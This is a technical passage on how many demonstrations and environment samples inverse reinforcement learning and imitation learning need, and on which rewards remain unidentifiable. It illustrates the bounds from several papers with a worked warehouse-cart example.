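The bound grows without limit as π_min approaches zero. It reaches the 134,000 environment samples when the expert makes her rarest choice about once in 1,160 visits.

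These are lower bounds, but the number of queries known to be enough isn't much larger. With π_min = 0.25, a learner can query the expert 40 times at each of the 200 combinations, for 8,000 queries in total. The chance of missing at least one action is then at most 800 × 0.75⁴⁰, or 0.8%. Metelli and colleagues also extend their uniform-sampling method to an unknown expert. Their upper bound is about 14,500 samples for the expert's policy, compared with about 36 billion for the transitions.

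In their protocol as written, the driver answers a question each time the learner tests the floor. But her answers don't depend on where the cart goes next, so the learner can stop asking her after a few thousand questions and keep sampling the environment.

All of this assumes that the expert is exactly optimal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe two other common models, in which she favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. In one, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the best return available after that action and β sets how random she is. With β = 1, a driver who goes east 75% of the time and north 25% values east about 1.10 points more than north. If the split were 70 to 30, the difference would be about 0.85. The learner now has to estimate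 how often she takes each action, and the number of demonstrations this requires grows as 1/ε², as in the coin problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain the same growth rate for a closely related model. The squared error in their reward parameters falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many.

### Recordings instead of questions

The learner can rarely choose a bay and ask the driver what she would do there. Lazzati and colleagues instead assume that the learner has two fixed sets of recordings. One contains the expert's demonstrations, and the other contains episodes by somebody who explores more widely, such as a trainee or a robot that moves partly at random. The explorer doesn't have to drive well, but wherever the expert goes, the explorer must sometimes take the expert's action.

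Lazzati and colleagues also relax the definition of a feasible reward, because recordings can't show what the expert would do in states she never reaches. They require only that her policy earn the highest expected return from the start of the episode. A cart that copies her on her own routes never reaches the other states, so its behaviour there doesn't affect the return. The learner therefore needs her action only in the states she reaches.

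Their first algorithm, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), uses the demonstrations to list what the driver did for every combination of bay and step that appears in them. They assume that she always does the same thing in the same bay at the same step, so one appearance is enough. The algorithm uses the exploratory recordings to estimate where actions lead.

The number of demonstrations depends on the rarest combination that the driver visits. If its probability is ρ, N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − ρ)ᴺ, so the formula is the same as for a rare action, with ρ in place of π_min. For example, if the driver is in bay 9 at step 17 on 2% of days, about 228 demonstrations will include this at least once with 99% probability. To catch all of her combinations at once, of which there are at most 200, takes no more than about 490. Lazzati and colleagues' bound on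 the number of demonstrations grows in this way and doesn't contain ε. The bound on exploratory recordings does, and its main term is

(H³Z/ε²) × log(1/δ) × (log(1/δ) + S_max),

up to constants and logarithms. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the explorer can reach, at most 800 in the warehouse, and S_max is the largest number of states that the explorer can reach at any one step. Ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many exploratory recordings and no more demonstrations.

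The number of demonstrations can be large even when it doesn't depend on ε. Suppose the cart skids with probability 0.2 at each step, and the driver reaches some bay only after five skids in a row. This happens about once in 3,125 days, and seeing it at least once with 99% probability takes about 14,400 demonstrations. Someone who only wants to imitate her can ignore such a bay, which is why the earlier calculation for ε = 0.01 needed only about 370 demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to find every situation she gets into, so the learner can't ignore the bay. The guarantee is also only an upper bound, and they leave lower bounds for fixed recordings to future work.

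### Actions that nobody recorded

Even exploratory recordings leave gaps. If nobody ever drove west out of bay 7, the learner can only find a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger one around it. Lazzati and colleagues define these sets using every transition model that agrees with the true one wherever the explorer went. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards under which the driver's policy is optimal in all of these models, and the *super-feasible set* contains those under which it is optimal in at least one. They prove that the learner cannot get a tighter pair from the recordings.

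For example, suppose that in bay 7 at step 19 the driver goes north. The immediate reward is 0, and north leads to a bay worth 0.6 at step 20. The best bay at step 20 is worth 1 and the worst is worth −1. If west led to the best bay, north would still be optimal as long as the reward for west was at most −0.4, so any such reward is consistent with the driver's choice wherever west leads. If west led to the worst bay, its reward could be as high as 1.6, so anything higher is ruled out. Between −0.4 and 1.6, the answer depends on where west leads, which no demonstration shows. If the learner found out that west leads to a bay worth 0.2, it would know that the reward for west is at most 0.4.

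IRLO's estimates of the two sets are close but may be too large, so a reward in the inner estimate might not be feasible. A second algorithm, PIRLO (the P is for "pessimistic"), prevents this. It considers every transition model within a margin of error of the recorded frequencies. It counts a reward as surely feasible only if the driver's choices are optimal under the least favourable of these models, and rejects a reward only if they are not optimal even under the most favourable. With high probability, the true feasible set contains the inner estimate and lies inside the outer one.

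This stronger guarantee adds a term that grows as H⁶/ε² to the required number of exploratory recordings, but the number of demonstrations stays the same. The extra recordings come from the explorer, who doesn't have to be an expert or even a person.

PIRLO can also classify a reward written by hand or produced by another algorithm as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on recordings of highway driving.

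### When demonstrations are the only data

In the most common arrangement, the learner has nothing but the expert's own recordings. These then have to show both what she does and where her actions lead. IRLO still works, because the expert can serve as her own explorer, but the bound on the number of demonstrations becomes

(H³S_E/ε²) × log(1/δ) × (log(1/δ) + S_max),

plus the term for the rarest situation, again up to constants and logarithms. S_E is the number of combinations of state and step that she visits. The cost of estimating the environment has moved onto the human, and ten times the accuracy now takes 100 times as many demonstrations. The driver has to repeat the same moves on the same slippery floor until the learner knows how often the cart skids.

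The number of actions doesn't appear in this bound, but that isn't an advantage, because the recordings contain only one action per situation and the learner finds out nothing about the other three actions.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that this gap limits which reward functions a learner can be sure about, however many demonstrations it has. If the expert always takes the same action in a given situation and her demonstrations are the only data, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives her action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in every situation she visits.

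For example, suppose that going north out of bay 3 takes the cart over a bumpy strip. The driver dislikes the bumps but goes north because it leads to the dock. East is smooth but leads back to the waiting area. The natural reward gives north −0.2, east 0 and the dock 1. But nobody recorded a trip east, so the learner can't rule out that east leads to the dock too, which would make going north a mistake under this reward. Because the learner can't confirm that the reward is feasible, the sub-feasible set excludes it. The same happens to any reward under which the driver accepts something unpleasant now to get something better later.

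In effect, the rewards that survive rate each of the driver's own moves at least as highly as any other. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL comes close to behavioural cloning and inherits its limits. A little other data helps, though. They prove that if the learner knows where one alternative leads, and the expert's action leads somewhere else, then some surely feasible reward gives the alternative more immediate reward than the expert's action. A robot could find out where east leads by trying it for a while.

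Lazzati and Metelli use only demonstrations and accept the ambiguity. Their algorithm returns an average over a bounded part of the feasible set, weighted so that every policy the expert could have shown counts equally. This gives a definite reward to plan with, but the choice of reward comes from the weighting, not from further evidence about the driver.

In imitation learning, Li and colleagues find a similar division between the demonstrations the human must provide and the interaction the learner needs with the environment. Their lower bound on interaction grows with the number of environments the learner has to consider possible, but their lower bound on demonstrations doesn't. The interaction bound also shrinks quickly as demonstrations accumulate.

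### Labelling somebody else's driving

Zhao and colleagues study a different setting, in which someone else drives and the expert gives feedback at every step. She either names the action she would take or says whether the recorded action is one she might take. She therefore has to give 20 labels per episode, unless the recordings are of her own driving and so already contain the answers.

Zhao and colleagues measure error in return, not in the entries of a reward table. For a given policy and two rewards, they calculate how much the policy's value differs under the two rewards at each step, averaged over the states the policy visits, and take the largest difference over the steps. A mistake about a bay that the policy enters once a year therefore hardly counts. To compare whole sets of rewards, they use the formula that turns the tables V and A into a feasible reward, which they call the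 *reward mapping*. The learner estimates this mapping, and the error is the largest difference between the true and estimated rewards for the same V and A.

Their guarantee also requires the estimated reward never to exceed the true one. If the recordings contain little about bay 9, the learner might estimate its reward as 0.8 when the true reward is −1. A planner that searches for high reward would then send the cart there. The algorithm therefore subtracts a penalty from its estimate, and the penalty is larger where the recordings contain less data.

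To see why this helps, suppose the driver's policy is worth 12 points under the true reward and 11.9 under the estimated one. A planner that finds the best policy for the estimated reward gets one worth at least 11.9 under that reward. The true reward is at least as high as the estimated one everywhere, so this policy is also worth at least 11.9 under the true reward, and the cart loses at most 0.1 points. With Metelli and colleagues' table-entry distance, the guarantee for the same ε of 0.1 was a loss of at most 4 points.

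The number of episodes depends on coverage, which Zhao and colleagues express as a number C*. For each state, action and step, they divide how often the policy of interest gets there by how often the recordings do. They add up these ratios and divide by HS. If the recordings are of a driver who never varies, and her own policy is the one of interest, every ratio is 1 and C* is at most 1. If another driver takes each of her moves a tenth as often as she does, C* is up to 10. If the other driver never takes one of them, C* is infinite. With enough coverage, the required number of episodes is of order

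H⁴SC* log N / ε² + H²SC* / (π_min ε),

up to logarithms. Here log N measures how varied the candidate tables V are, and it is at most about S.

Only the second term depends on how rarely the expert takes some of her actions, and it grows as 1/ε, not 1/ε². That term disappears if she says yes or no to the recorded action, because her answer shows whether that action is on her list.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H²SC* min(S, A)/ε² episodes. For the warehouse, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 1,000 times smaller than the upper bound. In their hard problems, the expert always takes the same action at a given bay and step, so one label for each bay and step would reveal her whole policy. The 1/ε² is therefore unlikely to come from the difficulty of learning what she does.

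If the recordings are all of the expert's own driving, the upper bound becomes H³S log N/ε². The 1/ε² factor then applies to the driving she has to record, as in Lazzati and colleagues' analysis. The guarantee covers only her own routes, which is enough for planning in the same warehouse. It works partly because any action missing from the recordings gets a penalty of order H, which strongly discourages the planner from choosing moves she didn't make.

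Lazzati and colleagues object that Zhao and colleagues' rewards make the expert only approximately optimal, and only when the recordings come from a policy close enough to hers. They point out that a reward of 0 for the expert's own actions and −1 for all others always makes her exactly optimal. This is correct, but that reward only encodes what she did, so it is also an example of their own negative result.

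In Zhao and colleagues' online version, the learner chooses the actions and the expert labels each step. The learner first explores without a reward, so that its recordings cover whatever any policy might do. The number of actions A then replaces C* in the upper bound, and the lower bound is of order H³SA min(S, A)/ε² episodes. The upper bound holds only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 5 × 10⁻²² in the warehouse, so it describes how the number of episodes grows at extreme accuracy, not how many a warehouse would need in practice.

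If the learner knows that the expert always gives the same label at a given bay and step, she can stop after at most 200 labels, because repeat labels add nothing new. The remaining episodes can run without her. Both bounds count episodes, each with 20 labels, so they make the expert's share of the cost look as large as the environment's.

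## What can no number of demonstrations reveal?

The sample counts so far are for finding the feasible set. Finding that set exactly still doesn't identify which reward in it is the driver's, and more recordings from the same warehouse can't narrow the choice.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They showed that when rewards depend only on the state, a policy is optimal exactly when the reward satisfies a list of linear inequalities. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) starts from this result. In each bay, the driver's action must be worth at least as much as each of the other three. If her choice depends only on the bay, that makes 30 inequalities for ten unknown rewards, and many different sets of rewards satisfy all 30. Further recordings can make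 the learner surer of which action she takes, but they don't add an inequality.

### Muffin, cake or soup

Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single choice between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. The expert's true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup, so she always takes the muffin.

A reward of 1 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 0.99 for the soup also makes the muffin the best choice, so it is feasible, although it is badly wrong about the other two. If the muffins ran out, a robot that planned with this reward would serve her soup. Watching her for ten thousand breakfasts wouldn't prevent this, because she takes the muffin every time.

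Relaxing the definition of a feasible reward doesn't help either. Lazzati and colleagues score each candidate reward by how much the expert would lose under it by acting as she does. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup scores 0.01, and it describes her tastes almost perfectly. Swapping the values for the cake and the soup also gives a score of 0.01. A reward of −1 for the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup scores 2, so her behaviour does count against that one. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that identifying her true reward requires further information, such as her preferences between the options.

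### Changes that leave her route the same

Tasks with several steps allow more kinds of change. Suppose the cart is in bay 3 at step 19, and the floor isn't slippery. North leads over a bumpy strip to bay 5, and east leads to bay 8. The driver's true reward is −0.2 for going north and 0 for going east. At step 20 she earns 1 in bay 5 or 0 in bay 8, whatever she does there. She goes north, and she would still do so after any of these changes:

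| Change to the reward | North | East | Step 20 in bay 5 | Step 20 in bay 8 | Total via north | Total via east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Halve every reward | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.5 from every reward | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Move 1 point from bay 5 to the moves that lead there | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lower the reward for east by 1 | −0.2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 |

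Moving points from a state to the moves that lead there is an example of *potential shaping*. This method assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor (1 in the warehouse). Along a route, each potential is added on the way into a state and subtracted on the way out, so only the first state's potential is left, and it is the same for every route from there. In the table, Φ is 1 for bay 5 at step 20 and 0 everywhere else.

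*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes to the reward that keep the same actions optimal. These changes are the free choices in the formula for the feasible set, where V can be any table and A can take any positive values for the actions that aren't optimal.

These changes to the reward matter when the warehouse layout changes. Suppose the company swaps the two exits from bay 3, so that north leads to bay 8 and east leads to bay 5. The driver would now go east, for a total of 1 instead of the −0.2 from going north. A computer planning with the shaped reward would still go north, because its table gives 0.8 for north and nothing for reaching bay 5.

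Shaping does no harm if the reward depends on where the cart arrives, because the extra point then goes to whichever move leads to bay 5. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that such shaping leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment. A reward table with one number for each state and action doesn't have this guarantee.

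### An expert who varies her choices

An expert who always picks the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. Theorists therefore often assume an *entropy-regularised* expert, who maximises her reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for the randomness of her choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this expert as seeking to diversify her actions. As in the model with exp(Q/β), her choice probabilities reveal the gaps in value between actions. If λ = 1 and north is worth 0.8 more than east, she goes north in 69% of the cases in which she picks one of the two.

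This rules out some of the changes in the table. If λ is known, halving every reward would reduce the 69% to 60%, and lowering the reward for east by 1 would raise it to 86%. Subtracting a constant or shaping the reward would leave it at 69%.

Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much stays open. Given the expert's policy π, one can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward then fits:

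f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the reward and the policy don't depend on the step, the warehouse has 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies three independent numbers per bay, 30 in all, so ten rewards remain free, one per bay. With separate rewards for each step, 200 of the 800 remain free. A driver who never varies her choices also leaves 200 rewards free, but her policy only caps the other 600. If she varies her choices, her policy determines those 600 exactly, given the 200 free ones.

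The learner still can't tell whether she likes being in bay 5 or likes the move that takes her there. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate rewards from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL.

### Rewards that don't change during the episode

If the reward function is the same at every step, an episode with a fixed end provides some of the missing information. With one step left, the driver cares only about the immediate reward, but with five left she also cares about where each action leads. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies this case for entropy-regularised experts in deterministic environments. With a single starting state, the driver's behaviour always reveals her preferences between complete routes. Whether it also reveals the reward for each action, up to a constant, depends on the environment's layout.

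For example, suppose the bays are coloured like a chessboard and every action takes the cart to a neighbouring bay, so the cart alternates between black and white. Suppose also that the reward is raised by 0.3 for every action in a black bay and lowered by 0.3 for every action in a white one. These changes cancel out over an even number of steps, and over an odd number they shift the total reward of every route from the same starting bay by the same amount. The driver behaves identically under the original and changed rewards, so no recording can reveal the difference.

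Letting the cart wait in one of the bays breaks the pattern. Kim and colleagues prove that, when every state and action can be reached from every other, the reward is identifiable up to a constant for long enough episodes if and only if the lengths of the possible loops have no common divisor greater than 1. Waiting in place is a loop of length 1, so one bay where the cart can wait is enough. They advise neuroscientists who infer what a mouse wants from its path through a maze to give the mouse the option of staying put.

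When actions have random outcomes, demonstrations can again fail to reveal the reward. In an example from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a completely random state. An expert who values one state 10 points above the rest behaves exactly like one who values all states equally, since neither can influence where she goes. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to environments with random outcomes. Their main condition is that different sequences of actions produce enough variety in the expected time spent in each state.

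In the warehouse, the reward may change at every step, and neither result applies. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out that somebody who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. They deal with changing rewards by assuming that the rewards are simple. One of their methods provably finds, in polynomial time, a reward that changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the end of the episode, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward explains the expert's behaviour there, and then starts a new interval. Their other method looks for rewards that combine a small number of unknown features.

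These assumptions can make a reward easier to interpret, but they aren't evidence about the driver. If her wishes changed at step 10 but a constant reward explained the same behaviour, the method would return the constant reward. Several rewards can also have equally few changes, and the algorithm then picks one of them.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues treat any source of data as a function of the reward. Two rewards that produce the same data can't be told apart, even with unlimited data. Here are some of their results for a single known environment:

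| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal expert who uses every optimal action | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Recordings of that expert | The same changes, and most of the reward in states she never visits |
| The policy of an entropy-regularised expert | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among the places it may lead |
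| The exact return of every possible route from the start | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards that no route can collect |

Even a learner that knows the exact return of every route can't work out the reward for each step. Comparisons can leave less uncertainty about those rewards under an idealised model of human error, provided that people compare fragments of routes as well as whole ones.

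Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the computer only has to find an optimal policy in the same warehouse, because any reward that fits the data leads to one, but it can be harmful in a different environment. Suppose east out of bay 4 leads to bay 5 with probability 0.8 and to bay 9, where people work, with probability 0.2. The driver's true reward is 0 for arriving in bay 5 and −1 for arriving in bay 9. She would behave the same way under a reward of −0.5 for bay 5 and 1 for bay 9, because both give east an expected reward of −0.2. If the floor gets wet and the cart skids to bay 9 half of the time, the true expected reward falls to −0.5, while the other rises to 0.25. A computer that planned with the second reward might now choose east because it often leads to bay 9.

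Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, for any choice of expected rewards in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits all the old data perfectly. The result requires that the reward can depend on the next state, so it doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

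### Watching her in a second warehouse

Combining sources of data helps only if they leave different aspects of people's preferences undetermined. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar gaps within one environment, and suggest collecting data in several environments.

Cao and colleagues give conditions under which demonstrations in two environments determine the reward up to a constant. The two experts are entropy-regularised and have the same reward, but their transition probabilities or discount factors differ. Each expert's behaviour determines the reward except for one unknown value per state. Because the experts share a reward, there is one equation for each state and action, so ten bays and four actions give 40 equations for 20 unknown values. These equations are sufficient if the two environments differ enough.

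In the example with the swapped exits, the true reward predicts that the driver goes north 23% of the time, while the shaped reward predicts 69%. Both rewards fitted the original layout equally well.

### Designing the choices

Amin and Singh let the learner design the environments in which it observes an expert. They assume the expert is optimal and her reward depends only on the state, and they separate two kinds of ambiguity about that reward. Doubling every reward or adding a constant to each doesn't change the expert's behaviour in any environment, so the learner doesn't need to know the reward's scale or offset. They call this ambiguity *representational unidentifiability*. Any other ambiguity is *experimental*, and the learner can remove it by choosing the right environments.

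If the learner can decide where every action leads, it can proceed as follows:

1. It pairs up the bays. In each bay, the driver can stay or move to the partner bay, and her choice shows which of the two she prefers. The winners go on to the next round. With ten bays, it takes four rounds to find the best one and four more to find the worst.
2. The learner gives the best bay a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. In each of the other eight, the driver chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that takes her to the best bay with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If she stays, the bay is worth at least p. If she gambles, it is worth at most p.
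3. The learner adjusts p for each bay and repeats, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

For example, suppose bay 4 is worth 0.7. The driver turns down a gamble with p = 0.5, accepts one with p = 0.75 and turns down one with p = 0.625. After three more gambles, the learner knows that the bay is worth between 0.688 and 0.703.

Six gambles per bay give an accuracy of 0.01, so the whole procedure takes 14 experiments. In general, the number of experiments grows as log(d/ε) for d states. This formula understates the human effort, because each experiment shows the driver's choice in every bay at once. The procedure needs nine choices to find the best bay, nine to find the worst and 48 gambles, or 66 choices in total, and that total grows roughly in proportion to the number of bays. Ten times the accuracy, however, takes only three or four more gambles per bay, because the expert always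 answers correctly and the learner doesn't have to average out any noise.

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that a learner could control an environment so completely. They also study a learner that can only choose from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes that differ in where the walls are. Their greedy method chooses the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan to do about as well.

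They test this on 10 × 10 grids where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. For comparison, they give an algorithm the agent's full policy in a single maze, and it chooses a reward using Ng and Russell's heuristic, which favours rewards that make the observed policy much better than the alternatives. Even with the best of many mazes and settings, the largest error for any square averaged more than 5.

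### Correcting mistakes as they happen

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person whose general wishes stay the same across many tasks. In the warehouse, the driver might always want to keep clear of people, while each day's task adds its own known reward, such as points for reaching a certain bay. The computer has to learn the general wishes, which again depend only on the state.

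If the computer can choose the tasks, it can run a binary search by varying the known reward. In each bay, the driver can stay or go to a reference bay. If she stays even though the task takes 0.5 points off her current bay, that bay is worth at least 0.5 more to her than the reference. Seven demonstrations determine all the rewards to within 0.01, however many bays there are. Here too, a demonstration covers every bay, so with ten bays the driver makes 63 choices in total.

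If the computer can't choose the tasks, it may never identify the reward. If the same task came up every day, the driver would have nothing new to show after the first demonstration, but the computer could copy her and make no more mistakes. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes. For each task, the computer proposes a policy, and the driver demonstrates her own only if the computer's is worse by more than ε.

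Their algorithm keeps track of an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible, and it plans with the reward at the centre. When the driver corrects it, her demonstration rules out the half of the ellipsoid in which the computer's policy would have been at least as good as hers. The algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With ten bays, this reduces the volume by about 5% per mistake. Rewards very close to the true one always survive, so the volume can't shrink forever. The number of mistakes is at most

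2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of states minus one. For ten bays and an average loss of ε = 0.1 per step, that is about 860 corrections, whether there are a thousand tasks or a million.

Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes any algorithm makes grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε). In their hard problems, the computer must judge in each task whether one state's reward is above or below the middle of its remaining range, so it is wrong half the time. If the driver demonstrates single routes instead of complete policies, their upper bound grows by a factor of 1/ε², since one route on a slippery floor is a noisy sample of her policy.

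The driver does more work in this arrangement than in ordinary IRL, because she has to check each proposal as well as give demonstrations.

### Too little data and the wrong data

More data reduces the error from a small sample, but it doesn't help distinguish between two rewards that predict the same data.

The two limits meet when a second environment is only slightly different from the first. Cao and colleagues note that the equations linking two similar environments can be unstable, so that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. To see how much this matters, suppose that each exit from bay 3 leads to the other exit's bay with probability q, and that the driver is entropy-regularised with λ = 1. The learner wants to know, with 99% confidence, whether her reward is the true one from the table or the shaped one. The number of times it has to see her choose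 between north and east is approximately:

| q | North under the true reward | North under the shaped reward | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 69.0% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 64.6% | 69.0% | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 250,000 |
| 0 | 69.0% | 69.0% | No number is enough |

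## How many demonstrations are needed only to perform as well as the expert?

A company that wants its cart to drive as well as its driver may not need to know what she wants, because it can use imitation learning. Unlike the main lower bounds for IRL, those for imitation learning are bounds on the amount of human behaviour needed. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, so that an episode in the warehouse earns at most 20. Then no method can guarantee an average loss of one point or less with fewer than about 450 demonstrations, and simple copying needs at most about 770.

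### Copying until the first unfamiliar bay

In a small warehouse, behavioural cloning uses the recordings to build a table of the driver's action for each bay and step. If the driver always does the same thing in the same bay at the same step, every entry in the table is correct. But the table has no entry for a combination of bay and step that doesn't appear in the recordings, and the clone acts arbitrarily there.

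The cost of the gaps follows in three steps:

1. At any one step, the chance that the driver is in a bay that none of the N recordings include at that step is at most S/(eN), by the earlier calculation about covering a map. For ten bays this is 3.7/N.
2. The clone drives exactly as she would until it first reaches such a bay. If that happens at step t, it can lose at most the H − t + 1 points still available.
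3. Adding up over the steps gives an expected loss of at most S/(eN) × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1), which is S/(eN) × H(H + 1)/2.

The loss is therefore of order SH²/N, and getting it down to ε takes on the order of SH²/ε demonstrations. One factor of H arises because a gap can appear at any step, and the other because a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode. In the warehouse, the bound is 773/N points, so 773 demonstrations are enough for an expected loss of one point, and about 7,700 for a tenth of a point. With 40 steps instead of 20, one point would take about 3,000. The number of actions doesn't matter, because seeing the expert act once in a state reveals which action she takes there.

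### A warehouse where guessing is fatal

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method improves on cloning's SH²/N by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their hard problems, scaled to the warehouse, have ten bays. The cart starts in a bay drawn at random from the first nine. Eight of these are rare, each drawn with probability 1/(N + 1), and the ninth is common. If the cart takes the driver's action, it earns a point and its next bay is drawn the same way. Any other action sends it to the tenth bay, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

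There is about a 37% chance that none of the N recordings visits a given rare bay at a given step. If the cart reaches a bay at a step when no recording visited it, the learner has to guess among four actions, three of which are fatal. The chance of a fatal guess is about 2.2/N at each step, and the expected loss is one point when N is about 450. The designer of the problem sets the rarity of the bays based on N, so no single warehouse is this hard for every N.

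The two bounds for imitation are within a factor of two of each other. The lower and upper bounds on learning the feasible reward set for the same warehouse were more than five orders of magnitude apart.

Asking the driver what to do along the way doesn't help here, because following her answers only produces ordinary demonstrations and ignoring them sends the cart to the dead end.

### What a map of the floor saves

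A learner with a map of the hard warehouse would see that three of the four actions lead to a place the driver never goes, and would choose the fourth.

| What the learner has | Loss that some method guarantees | Loss that no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| N demonstrations | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| N episodes in which it can question the expert | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| N demonstrations and the transition probabilities | The smaller of SH³ᐟ²/N and H√(S/N) | SH/N, and also H³ᐟ²/N with three or more states |

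The entries leave out constants and apply to a driver who always makes the same choice in the same situation. The lower bound of SH/N comes from a warehouse in which the cart can never leave the bay it starts in. If that bay isn't in the recordings, a map doesn't show which action earns points there, so the learner has to guess at all 20 steps. With the warehouse's dimensions, reducing the expected loss to one point takes about 50 demonstrations.

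The method behind the upper bound, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the driver wherever the first half shows what she does. It uses the second half to estimate where she ends up after passing through a bay that the first half missed, then chooses the remaining actions so that the cart ends up in each place about as often as she does.

The power of 3/2 arises because the learner can simulate everything it has already seen her do, so only the routes through unrecorded bays are uncertain. By step t, the total probability of those routes is at most about St/N. Using N recordings to estimate how a share p of the episodes divides among S bays leaves an error of about √(Sp/N). Substituting p = St/N gives S√t/N, and summing over H steps gives SH³ᐟ²/N.

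The 2020 paper left open whether a better method could reach SH/N. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that H³ᐟ² is unavoidable with three or more states, and that MIMIC-MD can run in polynomial time. In its hard problem, the cart occasionally enters a side room with two exits, one of which leads to a bay that earns a point at every remaining step. The driver's choice of exit changes from step to step without any pattern, and the recordings miss a fixed share of these choices. Wrong guesses partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows as √H instead of H. The loss builds up over the episode, which contributes the other factor of H.

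A driver who sometimes leaves by the worthless exit isn't optimal. If the learner can assume that the driver is optimal, a single observed choice is much more informative, and Rajaraman, Han and colleagues give a method whose loss on this problem grows only as H/N, up to logarithmic factors. With three states and rewards only at the last step, the loss doesn't depend on the horizon. Assuming that the expert is pursuing a goal can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but only if the learner knows how the environment works. Without that knowledge, the SH²/N lower bound holds even for an optimal expert.

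In practice, a simulator can replace the known probabilities. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, run the recorded actions many times in a simulator and stop whenever the cart reaches an unfamiliar state. This removes much of the luck from the recordings. For example, suppose the floor sends the driver to bay 5 or bay 9 equally often, but she reached bay 9 in 56 of 100 recordings. A method that matches the raw frequencies may learn to make an occasional wrong turn to reach 56%. After many replays of her actions, the estimate is close to 50%, so the wrong turn no longer improves the match.

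### Where the horizon comes from

Suppose now that the driver's action depends only on the bay. A recording that includes bay 4 at any step shows what she does there at every step. The clone goes wrong only if its route includes a bay that no recording includes. By the same calculation as before, the chance of this in an episode of any length is at most 3.7/N.

How many points a mistake can lose depends on how many the driver can earn in an episode. She can lose up to 20 points if she earns one for each step, but at most one if she earns a single point for reaching the dock.

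| Her action depends on | Up to 1 point per step | Up to 1 point per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The bay and the step | SH²/N (773/N) | SH/N (74/N) |
| The bay only | SH/N (74/N) | S/N (3.7/N) |

The figures in brackets are the bounds on the expected loss in the warehouse. One H in the SH² bound reflects the scale of the return, and disappears if ε is expressed as a fraction of the maximum return from an episode. The other H arises because the learner has 20 times as many habits to learn from a driver who has a separate habit for each step.

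Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a much more general version. Suppose the learner has a finite list Π of candidate policies, the expert's own deterministic policy is on it, and an episode earns between 0 and R points. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone loses at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. H isn't in the formula, but it can enter through R or through log|Π|. There are 4¹⁰ rules that assign one of four actions to each bay, and log|Π| is 13.9. There are 4²⁰⁰ rules that also depend on the step, and log|Π| is 277, which is 20 times larger. The SH² lower bound concerns the second kind of rule, so the two results don't conflict. (In a warehouse this small, the counting argument gives much better numbers. At δ = 0.05, the general formula needs about 2,800 demonstrations for one point with the simpler rules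 and 45,000 with the others.)

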